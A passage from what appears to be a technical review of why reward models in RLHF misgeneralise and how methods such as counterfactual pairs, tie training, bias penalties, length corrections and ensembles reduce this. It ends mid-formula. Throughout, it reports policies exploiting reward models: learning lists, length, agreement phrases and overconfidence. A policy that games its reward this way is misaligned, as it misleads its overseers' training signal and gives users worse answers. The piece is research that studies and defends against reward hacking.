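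Repeated querying can mean asking several people about the same pair of answers, which gives a better estimate of how many prefer each one but can't separate the effects of features that vary together. It can also mean asking about the policy's latest behaviour, which can add situations missing from the original recordings but rarely corrects scores for behaviour the policy has learned to avoid.

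### Reusing answers to other prompts

Developers can also construct the missing comparisons through counterfactual data augmentation, which adds examples in which one feature has changed and the rest, ideally, have not. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of spurious features from those that strengthen the influence of causal ones.

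Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, took the first approach by reusing answers from other prompts instead of writing new ones. Suppose the dataset contains two answers to a prompt about baking bread and two answers to a prompt about tax. For the bread prompt, their method adds pairs in which either bread answer beats either tax answer, and a pair in which the two tax answers tie. Length and formatting then appear about equally often in winning and losing answers, so they no longer predict which answer wins.

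The researchers started with 700,000 preference pairs, in which the chosen answer was longer about 60% of the time. Each pair could yield 14 new ones. They kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model had judged poorly, for a total of 2.4 million.

They also tested the method by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They then added the same phrase to a random subset of a language model's answers. In best-of-n sampling, the ordinary reward model selected answers with the phrase more often than the robust one did.

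A policy trained with DPO on the robust model's labels wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 for one trained on the ordinary model's labels. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 52%, up from 33%, but its uncorrected win rate rose only from 41% to 43%. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on whether the length correction is right.

This method doesn't require a list of the spurious features, but they must be properties of the answer alone. It is poorly suited to sycophancy in which the answer agrees with the user, because that agreement depends on what the user said and usually disappears when the answer is moved to another prompt. A deep network could also learn to ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in on-topic ones.

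### Letting a language model name the causal features

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asked a language model which features should determine quality. Their method, CROME, has three steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists features such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these features better or worse, and the better version becomes the preferred one.
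3. The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

The third step deals with side effects of the second. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, training on the rewritten pair rewards both changes. When the pair is placed under an unrelated question, clarity no longer matters, so labelling it a tie discourages the reward model from using the difference in length.

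The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench. All the reward models use Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one. Liu and colleagues produced the results for the mixed dataset, and Srivastava and colleagues produced those for UltraFeedback.

| Dataset | Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Preferences only | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
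| Mixed | Answers from other prompts | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences only | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Answers from other prompts | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| UltraFeedback | CROME | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

Reusing answers improved hard chat scores in both experiments. It raised safety scores and lowered reasoning scores in the first but did the reverse in the second, so its effect on those areas seems to depend on the data. CROME had the best average. With Bradley–Terry reward models, its lead over Liu and colleagues' method shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0, and it did worse on hard chat.

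CROME doesn't require anyone to know the spurious features, but the language model has to identify the causal ones correctly. If it listed "technical depth" as causal, its improved answers might contain more jargon, and the reward model would learn from the labels to favour it. When the researchers replaced Gemini with Gemma 3 27B, an open model they describe as weaker, CROME's lead over Liu and colleagues' method halved to 2.6 points. They suggest that the method's strength goes beyond the language model's knowledge, which is reasonable because a lead remained, but the choice of language model evidently matters too.

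The pairs also carry traces of the model that wrote them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on answers from a single pair of language models with DPO on answers from a larger pool ranked by a judge. Training went very differently in the two cases, and the paper attributes the difference to systematic signals in the single-pair data beyond the intended preference. CROME is partly protected against this because the rewritten answer is preferred when it improves on the original and rejected when it is worse, so the rewriter's style isn't always rewarded.

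Srivastava and colleagues also prove that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. Going from 100 spurious features to 10,000 would roughly double the number of examples. But the proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that spurious features don't change when a causal feature does. Their own example, in which length changes with clarity, violates the second assumption.

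### Labelling answers as equal

Tie training, proposed by Moya and colleagues, uses pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. Each tied pair enters the data with both possible labels, or with a winner picked at random. For a pair with score difference $m$ and both labels, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{-m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{m})$$

This is lowest, at 0.69, when $m$ is zero.

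In the quality-and-length example, if two answers are equally good but one is three units longer, their scores differ by $3b$. With the wrong weights, (1, 1), the difference is 3 and the loss is 1.55. The loss on this pair is lowest only when $b = 0$. The ordinary pairs still require the weights to add up to 2, so $a$ must be 2. One tied pair is therefore enough to recover the true weights if training continues for long enough.

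The answers don't have to be exactly equal in quality. If the longer one is really better by 0.3, the tie requires $0.3a + 3b = 0$, which gives weights of (2.22, −0.22). The reward model then penalises length slightly, but its weights are still much closer to the true ones than (1, 1).

In Moya and colleagues' hotel task, irrelevant details correlated with a hotel's true value during training. They added ties equal to 30% of the data. The table shows how often the language model chose the better hotel.

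| Training data | Correlation holds | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties also had more data, but that is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because both kinds of tie added the same amount of data and one kind helped more. In the neural network that had not improved with additional ordinary preferences, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of a sufficiently large dataset. In linear models, ties reduced the weights on spurious features only to a third of their former size.

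The hotel experiment trained the policy directly with DPO, so it didn't test a separate reward model. The evidence from reward models for language is mixed. When Liu and colleagues left out their tied pairs, the policy's length-corrected win rate fell only from 52.5% to 51.7%. Srivastava and colleagues found that CROME performed better with every kind of tie they tried than without ties.

Ties may take little effort to collect, because annotators can mark two answers as equally good. Developers often discard such pairs. Liu and colleagues, for example, used a dataset whose compilers had deleted pairs with similar scores because those pairs were more likely to be mislabelled.

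### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. *Selective Tie Learning*, the follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues, uses this to choose among ties. The researchers first train a model on preferences alone, then keep the ties to which it gives the largest score differences. For their simplified policies, they show that the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

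$$m \tanh(m/2)$$

A tie with a score difference of 3 is therefore worth about six times as much as one with a difference of 1.

They tested this with DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In another task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test. Selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy on that task, compared with 59.3% for random ones. The advantage shrank as the selection approached the whole pool of ties.

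The researchers made these ties by replacing the irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis, so they knew which features were spurious and could be confident the answers were equal. In ordinary data, a large score difference between supposedly equal answers might mean the annotator was wrong. Selecting the largest differences would then favour mislabelled pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to construct reliable ties.

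Developers can also label equally good pairs in one direction, for example by preferring the shorter answer if chosen answers are usually longer. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) calibrates such labels to cancel the average bias in the original preferences. Random labels leave that bias in place but need no calibration. Too many labels favouring shorter answers could make the model penalise length, as the newer reward models did in the maths test. Neither kind of label removes the correlation between style and quality in the original pairs.

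A tie also can't be more accurate than the judgement of the person who declares it. In a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter considers annotators who can tell only whether an answer looks good after careful checking, not whether it is good. The respondent accepts that ties can't take a model beyond that judgement. Ties can still make the model rely less on features that impress only a careless reader.

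### Asking people for their reasons

A person who picks a large red box over a small blue one could simply explain that it was larger. Hwang and colleagues built a method called ReCouPLe that uses such reasons. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, $u$, which defines a direction. The reward model represents the robot's behaviour as another list, $\phi$, and splits it into a part along that direction and a remainder:

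$$\phi_{\text{reason}} = \frac{\phi \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{rest}} = \phi - \phi_{\text{reason}}$$

Each part contributes to the reward. In the strict version of the method, the first contribution alone must predict the person's choice, and the second must be the same for both trajectories. A looser version requires only that the first contribution differ more between the trajectories than the second does.

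The reason alone doesn't guarantee that the network uses size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could represent colour along the direction for "larger" and still fit all the data. In the experiments, the reason stayed the same while the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, so only size, not colour, fitted the reason in every task.

The table shows accuracy on camera images after the researchers swapped the colours, when the reward models had trained on four tasks.

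| Method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, each task separately | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Preferences, all tasks together | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Reasons as an additional prediction target | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The first row shows almost complete reliance on colour in two tasks. ReCouPLe helped less when the input was a list of numbers instead of an image. With four tasks, its average accuracy was 88%, compared with 86% for preferences from all tasks together.

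People don't have to explain every choice. In a two-task experiment with numerical inputs, accuracy on picking was 82% with reasons for every pair, 78% with reasons for a quarter of them, and 60% for joint training without reasons. Using 16 different phrasings of the reason raised accuracy to 87%.

A program supplied all these reasons, and they were always relevant. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy or costly and that they tested only in simulation. People may also be unaware of their actual reasons. Someone swayed by an answer's length might say they preferred it because it was more informative, and training would then associate informativeness with length.

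### Features nobody listed

A developer can list either the features that should not affect the reward or those that should. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the first approach and wrote counterfactual pairs for particular biases, noting that untargeted pairs sometimes fail because they aren't diverse enough. However, targeting particular biases doesn't correct any that the developer hasn't listed.

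CROME and ReCouPLe take the second approach, so they are less affected by an unlisted spurious feature, but an unlisted causal feature can be a problem. The strict version of ReCouPLe discourages the reward model from using anything except the stated reason. In a test with several possible reasons and misleading background colours, the strict version scored 71% and 76% on two tasks, while the looser version scored 79% and 90%.

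CROME's results on reWordBench are the most direct test of unlisted features, because its training pairs did not target the benchmark's paraphrases, irrelevant text and other harmless changes. CROME did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But most of the brittleness remained, as its accuracy dropped by 19.8% from the original RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for Liu and colleagues' method.

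Tie training can reduce reliance on unlisted features, but only if the ties vary enough. Suppose the reward model also gives a weight $c$ to list formatting, and quality, length and formatting always rise together in the ordinary pairs. Training from zero gives each a weight of 0.67. Now add one tie in which the longer answer has three more units of length and one more of formatting. This requires $3b + c = 0$, and gradient descent arrives at weights of 1.43 for quality, −0.29 for length and 0.86 for formatting. Overall reliance on the two spurious features has fallen, but the weight on formatting has risen. Repeating this tie would not bring both spurious weights to zero, but adding a second tie that differs only in length would.

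## How far do changes to the reward model and its training help?

Changes to the reward model can reduce its reliance on a feature that developers have identified, and combining several reward models protects against errors that only some of them make. Neither is reliable once developers optimise a policy against the resulting reward. A correction can remove a bias on test data but leave a bias among the answers the policy chooses between, and several reward models can all overrate the same answers.

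These remedies add no comparisons, so they can't determine what the existing data don't, such as how much of the reward should come from quality and how much from length. The developer has to supply the missing information, usually by naming a spurious feature or by assuming something about how the data arose.

### Penalising dependence on a feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want the score to stay the same when only an answer's length changes. Training for this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are hard to write. Instead, they sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual loss when the distribution of scores differs between bins.

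The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It uses a function $k$ that is 1 for identical scores and close to 0 for very different ones. If $u$ and $u'$ are random scores from the short bin, and $v$ and $v'$ are random scores from the long bin, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)]$$

If every short answer scores 0 and every long answer scores 1, a standard choice of $k$ gives $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.607 \approx 0.79$. If the two distributions are identical, the result is zero. The measure also detects differences in spread between groups with the same average.

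This penalty distorts the reward model when longer answers really are better on average. Suppose long answers are one unit longer than short ones and, on average, one unit better. The true reward, $2q$, then gives them 2 points more on average, so the penalty penalises the true reward as if it were biased. A reward model of the form $aq + bl$ gives long and short answers the same average reward only if $a + b = 0$, which means it penalises length as strongly as it rewards quality. Wang and colleagues' causal diagram excludes this case by assuming that the parts of an answer unaffected by length are also statistically independent of it.

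They also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. This lets chosen answers be longer and score higher on average than rejected ones.

In one experiment, users suggested an answer to a question, and "Yes, you are right" appeared in the chosen reply 80% of the time and in the rejected reply 20% of the time. For 93% of test prompts, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled replies. That share fell to 63% with the basic penalty and 20% with the conditional one. The suggested answer in these prompts was always correct, so the experiment measured reliance on the phrase rather than agreement with users' mistakes.

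Wang and colleagues then filtered sets of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and had the policy classify reviews as positive or negative. The table shows their results, averaged over three concepts in each dataset. Accuracy covers only reviews that mention the concept, and a bias of zero means that mentioning it doesn't shift the classification.

| Reviews | Penalty | Accuracy | Average size of bias |
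|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | None | 70% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Basic | 98% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Conditional | 99% | 0.6 |
| IMDB films | None | 74% | 18.2 |
| IMDB films | Basic | 88% | 11.7 |
| IMDB films | Conditional | 58% | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | None | 67% | 9.9 |
| Amazon shoes | Basic | 65% | 2.3 |
| Amazon shoes | Conditional | 82% | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias the most in every dataset, but on film reviews it also brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that guesses has no bias, so a low bias score means little unless the classifier is also accurate.

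### Splitting the representation

Wang and colleagues' method works only for features that a developer has named and can measure. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* argues that nobody can anticipate every feature a policy might exploit. Its method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into "causal" and "non-causal" parts and computes the reward from the causal part alone.

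Three terms added to the loss control what information each part of the representation holds. The first limits how much information the causal part can carry. The second requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation, so that training can't discard information. The third uses an adversary, a small network that learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part. Training changes the representation to make the adversary fail, so the non-causal part keeps nothing useful for predicting preferences.

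The paper reports more accurate reward models, better policies in maths and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. However, the loss separates features by whether they predict preference, and a spurious feature does predict preference in the training data. In the quality-and-length example, an adversary that received length could predict people's choices as well as one that received quality. Training would therefore push length into the causal part, where it affects the reward. The limit on information may remove weak cues, but it favours features that take little information to represent, and length probably takes less than quality.

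### What a proof of recovery assumes

Ng and colleagues prove that a model can recover the non-spurious factors behind a text under certain conditions. Their first theorem covers the case where the developer can measure a spurious attribute, such as length. The spurious factors are the hidden factors behind the text that depend on this attribute, and the rest are independent of it. If the text determines all the hidden factors, and the attribute influences the spurious ones enough, then a model that matches the joint distribution of text and attribute recovers the non-spurious factors. The model may represent these factors differently, but it loses no information about them. The attribute needs only two values, such as short and long.

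Real data are unlikely to separate this cleanly. A complete explanation usually takes more words than a partial one, so completeness isn't independent of length and would count as spurious under the theorem. A reward model trained on the remaining factors would lose information that people care about.

Their second theorem needs no measured attribute, but it needs several labellers and stronger assumptions.

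| Assumption | Do real preference data meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors | Probably only roughly, and most datasets record choices rather than rewards |
| There are at least as many independent sets of weights as hidden factors | With one set of weights per labeller, 40 labellers allow at most 40 factors |
| Every labeller responds to every non-spurious factor | Not if some labellers miss factual errors |
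| No spurious factor influences every labeller | Doubtful for length or a confident tone |

The last two assumptions are necessary because a factor that some labellers ignore looks like a personal bias, and a bias that all labellers share looks like a genuine preference.

In their text experiments, Ng and colleagues tested only the case with a measured attribute. They varied how often the spurious cue went with the right answer and recorded each method's worst accuracy. With the agreement phrase as the cue, their method's worst accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 0.47 for an ordinary reward model. With concepts in shoe reviews, the accuracies were 0.60, 0.34 and 0.31. Random scores gave 0.49 in both tests, so the best results were only modestly better than chance.

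Removing spurious factors also accounted for less than half of the improvement in worst accuracy on shoe reviews. A reward model trained on all the recovered factors, including the spurious ones, already had a worst accuracy of 0.55, and removing the spurious ones raised it to 0.60. Removing them did reduce average bias more substantially, from 0.42 to 0.15. The experiments used small, old language models (BERT and GPT-2) and didn't train a policy.

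### A length correction that fails under selection

Some corrections work on a finished reward model. One published method fits a smooth curve to the relationship between response length and score, then subtracts the curve's value from each score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to five reward models, four of them among the best available. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037.

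Best-of-n sampling, however, compares answers to the same prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward within prompts, all four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Length bias had returned, mostly in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five models favoured longer answers within prompts, the four leading ones more strongly than before.

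On AlpacaEval, the win rate of the selected answers fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one model.

A correction can create a bias. Suppose answers to a hard question are longer and score higher than answers to an easy one, but length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same question.

| Question | Length | Original score | Corrected score |
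|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Easy | 2 | 0 | −1.88 |
| Hard | 5 | 4 | −0.71 |
| Hard | 6 | 4 | −1.65 |

The best-fitting straight line through the original scores rises by 0.94 points per unit of length. Subtracting it removes the overall correlation between score and length. But the shorter answer to each question now scores 0.94 points higher, so best-of-n sampling will always choose it.

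For a straight-line correction, the effect of length within prompts changes as follows:

$$\text{slope after} = \text{slope before} - \text{overall slope}$$

The correction works if the two slopes on the right are equal. If the overall slope is negative, the correction adds a reward for length. This could have happened on GSM8K if hard problems had longer solutions with lower scores.

Developers can avoid this mistake by measuring length bias among responses to the same prompt. They can also apply only part of a correction and see whether the selected answers improve. If a partial correction improves them but the full one makes them worse, the full one was too strong. If even a small correction makes them worse, it is probably removing useful information.

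### Why a fixed test can't certify a correction

Measuring bias within prompts does not remove the difference between the test answers and the policy's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true reward of every test answer.

Their proof uses an example like the following. A reward model adds up an answer's quality, length and confidence, but only quality matters. The developer removes length from the sum. Among the test answers, the three features are uncorrelated, so the correction looks perfect. Among the policy's original answers, they may be correlated. If those answers follow a normal distribution in which each feature has a variance of 1, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, removing length changes the optimised policy's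 average quality by

$$-\frac{\text{correlation of length and quality}}{\beta}$$

The change in average confidence has the same form. With $\beta$ equal to 1, the same correction can have four different results:

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
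| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Only the top row shows an unqualified success. In the third row, the policy gives shorter but overconfident answers and has become slightly worse. This agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding that the same reward model can train one policy well and another badly.

The proof assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, the developer can reweight them to estimate the effect of optimisation. The estimate is poor when optimisation shifts the policy towards answers that the starting policy rarely gives, which is also when a reward model's errors do the most harm.

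Corrections can also change the scale of the scores without changing any rankings. If a correction halves every score difference, ranking accuracy stays the same, but a fixed KL penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the reward.

### When a length penalty makes a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues also trained policies to test whether a correction could shift a bias in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

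| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

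Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation moved from length to confidence. A plausible reason is that hedging takes extra words and, as Fein and colleagues found, reward models already penalise it. But the increase in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy. Brevity may also have reduced accuracy directly, because the model wrote less before committing to an answer.

Length also correlates with other features. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although the penalty didn't measurably increase sycophancy in the training experiment.

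Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it to another feature. That doesn't mean they all failed, and the linear correction from Fein and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, improved the selected answers for four of five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with best-of-n sampling or a short training run on at least two starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. These tests could still miss a bias that moved to an unmeasured feature.

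### Using disagreement between reward models

An ensemble of reward models, like the one in McKinney and colleagues' grid experiment, doesn't require anyone to name a spurious feature, but it helps only if its members make different errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much errors differ between reward models. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and their sample of the pretraining text. The team then trained each copy as a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate summaries.

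The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, for example, accuracy on the assistant task averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when one model picked the best of several answers, models built on other pretrained copies scored its choices much lower than it did. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models built on different copies disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

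Reward models built on the same pretrained copy agreed more and overrated each other's chosen answers. Much of the variation between reward models therefore came from pretraining, before any training on preference data. In the Reddit task, reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more about the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

The team had to make the models' scores comparable before combining them. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so each model can end up with a different constant, which makes the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. The team added a small term to the loss to keep the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

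The team then compared several ways of combining five models, including the mean and a more cautious score, the mean minus the standard deviation. An invented example with three models shows the difference:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Off-topic answer | 4.0, 0.0, 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.28 |
| Formulaic list | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.92 |

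Used alone, the model that gives the off-topic answer 4.0 would rank it first. The cautious score ranks that answer last because the models' scores for it differ so much. Neither method helps with the list, because all three models score it too highly.

The choice of formula made little difference, and the mean usually did about as well as any other. The source of the variation mattered more. On the Reddit task, summaries selected by the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble built on one pretrained copy raised this to 87.3%, and one built on five different copies to 90%.

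A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged those comparisons, so it may have made some of the same errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also rated the ensembles' results higher on both the Reddit and assistant tasks, but its ratings showed more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did. Ensembles helped little on factual summaries.

### Errors that every member shares

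Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies had become unlike both the starting policy and the preference data. They found five, and ensembles prevented none of them:

- The assistant wrote lists in about half of its answers.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied much longer passages from the posts.
- Factual summaries became very short.
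- Factual summaries left out numbers.

In the assistant data, only about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers contained lists, so people's choices showed no clear preference for them. Chosen Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, but far shorter than those the policy eventually wrote. The reward models had all generalised wrongly in the same way.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to where the models in an ensemble tend to disagree. Their disagreement is usually a good measure of uncertainty for cases near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but not for cases far from the data. A policy can move to answers far from that boundary, where all the models make the same mistake and their agreement looks like confidence. Averaging removed the random reward delusions in McKinney and colleagues' grid because each network had different ones, but it can't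 remove a preference for lists that all the models share, however many models the ensemble contains.

Pretraining five language models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as several scoring layers on one shared network, small trainable add-ons to a fixed model, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. The work on add-ons and weight averaging that Eisenstein and colleagues cite used models with the same pretraining, so it saved compute but lost the variation in pretraining that had helped most.

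### Reward models that reason or follow rubrics

In principle, writing out its reasoning could help a generative reward model capture features that an ordinary reward model fails to build from its inputs, like "scratched" in the robot experiments. For example, the model could work through a maths solution line by line and base its score on whether it found an error. A rubric can also leave out length and tone, so they have no direct weight in the score.

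A judge with a rubric can still use shortcuts when deciding whether an answer meets a criterion. If it tends to mark confident answers as accurate, a rubric that gives accuracy half the weight also rewards confidence. The general-purpose language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose flattering answers far more often than people or conventional reward models did. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower as a judge than the best conventional reward model. These results show that language model judges use shortcuts too, but the judges weren't necessarily trained to reason about rewards or given a detailed rubric.

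Z.ai reports that policies exploit conventional scorers more easily, which suggests the opposite, but Z.ai is describing a system it developed. A fair comparison would require training both kinds of reward model from the same language model and preferences, optimising a policy against each, and having independent judges compare the results.

Lamparth and colleagues' framework covers any reward expressed as a single number, including rubric scores and generative reward models. A high score on a fixed benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that either will stay accurate on a policy's answers. Combining judges has the same weakness as combining reward models. In Gehrmann's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other more often than human raters did, so a policy that learned to exploit one might well exploit the other too.

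## Is the problem tractable within RLHF?

Casper and colleagues labelled reward model misgeneralisation "Tractable" in the first version of their survey, from July 2023, and "Fundamental" in the second, from September. They left the supporting paragraph unchanged, so new evidence probably wasn't the reason for the change.

They call a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF. A problem is fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Better RLHF can still reduce a fundamental problem, but developers should then either avoid RLHF or compensate with other safety measures. (In one sentence Casper and colleagues write that RLHF "could" fully address these problems. They seem to have left out a "not", since they later write that it cannot.)

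In an appendix, Casper and colleagues call misgeneralisation a marginal case, because better sampling can and should reduce it. They still class it as fundamental because a finite sample can't perfectly represent a distribution that can produce an unlimited variety of inputs, and because the inputs a system receives in use will always differ from those in training and testing.

### Do these reasons single out RLHF?

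Both reasons are true, but they apply to all supervised learning. A network that identifies birds also learns from a finite set of photographs and later receives different ones. Casper and colleagues repeat the two reasons almost word for word to explain why a policy can misgeneralise even when its reward was correct throughout training.

Therefore, switching to another method that learns from examples would not solve the problem. DPO learns from the same finite comparisons, and language models that grade answers against a rubric have learned to judge from finite text. The two reasons don't apply to a program that checks a maths answer, or to a person who scores every output directly, which Casper and colleagues think may be necessary in some safety-critical situations. But programs can't judge most open-ended answers, and people can't score as many outputs as reinforcement learning needs.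 For most tasks that call for a reward model, no known alternative overcomes the problem either.

Casper and colleagues also apply their standard unevenly. The table compares their reasoning about four problems.

| Problem | Label | Why it persists | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators make simple mistakes | Tractable | People will always make some mistakes | Better working conditions and quality checks |
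| Attackers can exploit policies | Tractable | Certified robustness against practical attacks has proved out of reach | Robust optimisation |
| Training the reward model and policy together shifts the data | Tractable | Errors can build up once the policy stops giving varied answers | Training both at the same time, or other strategies |
| Reward models misgeneralise | Fundamental | A finite sample is never complete, and use differs from training | Better sampling |

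If reducing evaluators' mistakes is enough to make them a tractable problem, reducing misgeneralisation should be enough too. The third row is even harder to reconcile with the fourth. A reward model's errors do the most harm when the policy moves to answers unlike the training data, and Casper and colleagues write that developers usually solve this by collecting fresh preference labels.

Evaluators' random mistakes tend to average out, whereas training pushes a policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Casper and colleagues give two other reasons for treating misgeneralisation differently, but this one is stronger because it explains why a small error might matter. They make the point about reward hacking, which they say will always be possible if the reward model is imperfect.

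### Perfection or limited harm

No learned model is perfect, so it is more useful to judge a reward model by how much harm its errors can do at the level of optimisation developers actually apply.

Suppose a developer caps the reward between 0 and 1 and uses a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$. In the policy that best satisfies this objective, no answer can be more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely as it was originally. If the reward model is unreliable on a group of answers that the original policy gave with total probability $\varepsilon$, then

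$$\text{new probability of the group} \le \varepsilon\, e^{1/\lambda}$$

If a group of answers has an original probability of one in a billion and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the trained policy gives these answers at most 0.002% of the time, however inaccurately the reward model scores them. The training data therefore don't have to represent every possible text, only the kinds that the policy could come to produce often. It is reasonable to call the problem tractable in this sense.

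But when $\lambda$ is 0.05, the limit rises to 49%. To bring it back to 0.002%, the reward model would have to be reliable on answers about 22,000 times rarer. Better sampling can provide enough coverage for mild optimisation, but the coverage required grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

Casper and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that the problem may not be tractable within RLHF. One theoretical result is that unhackable proxies, meaning those that can never be raised in a way that lowers the true reward, are very rare in complex environments. This test demands perfection, because a proxy fails if even one change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, however slightly. They also cite a proof that developers should expect reward hacking by default under mild conditions, and experiments in which more capable agents were more likely to hack their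 rewards. The experiments are more worrying, because they suggest that a reward model good enough for one policy may not be good enough for its successor.

### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that popularised RLHF, has argued that distribution shift is manageable in some circumstances. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When the distribution shifts in such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up.

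His formal goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

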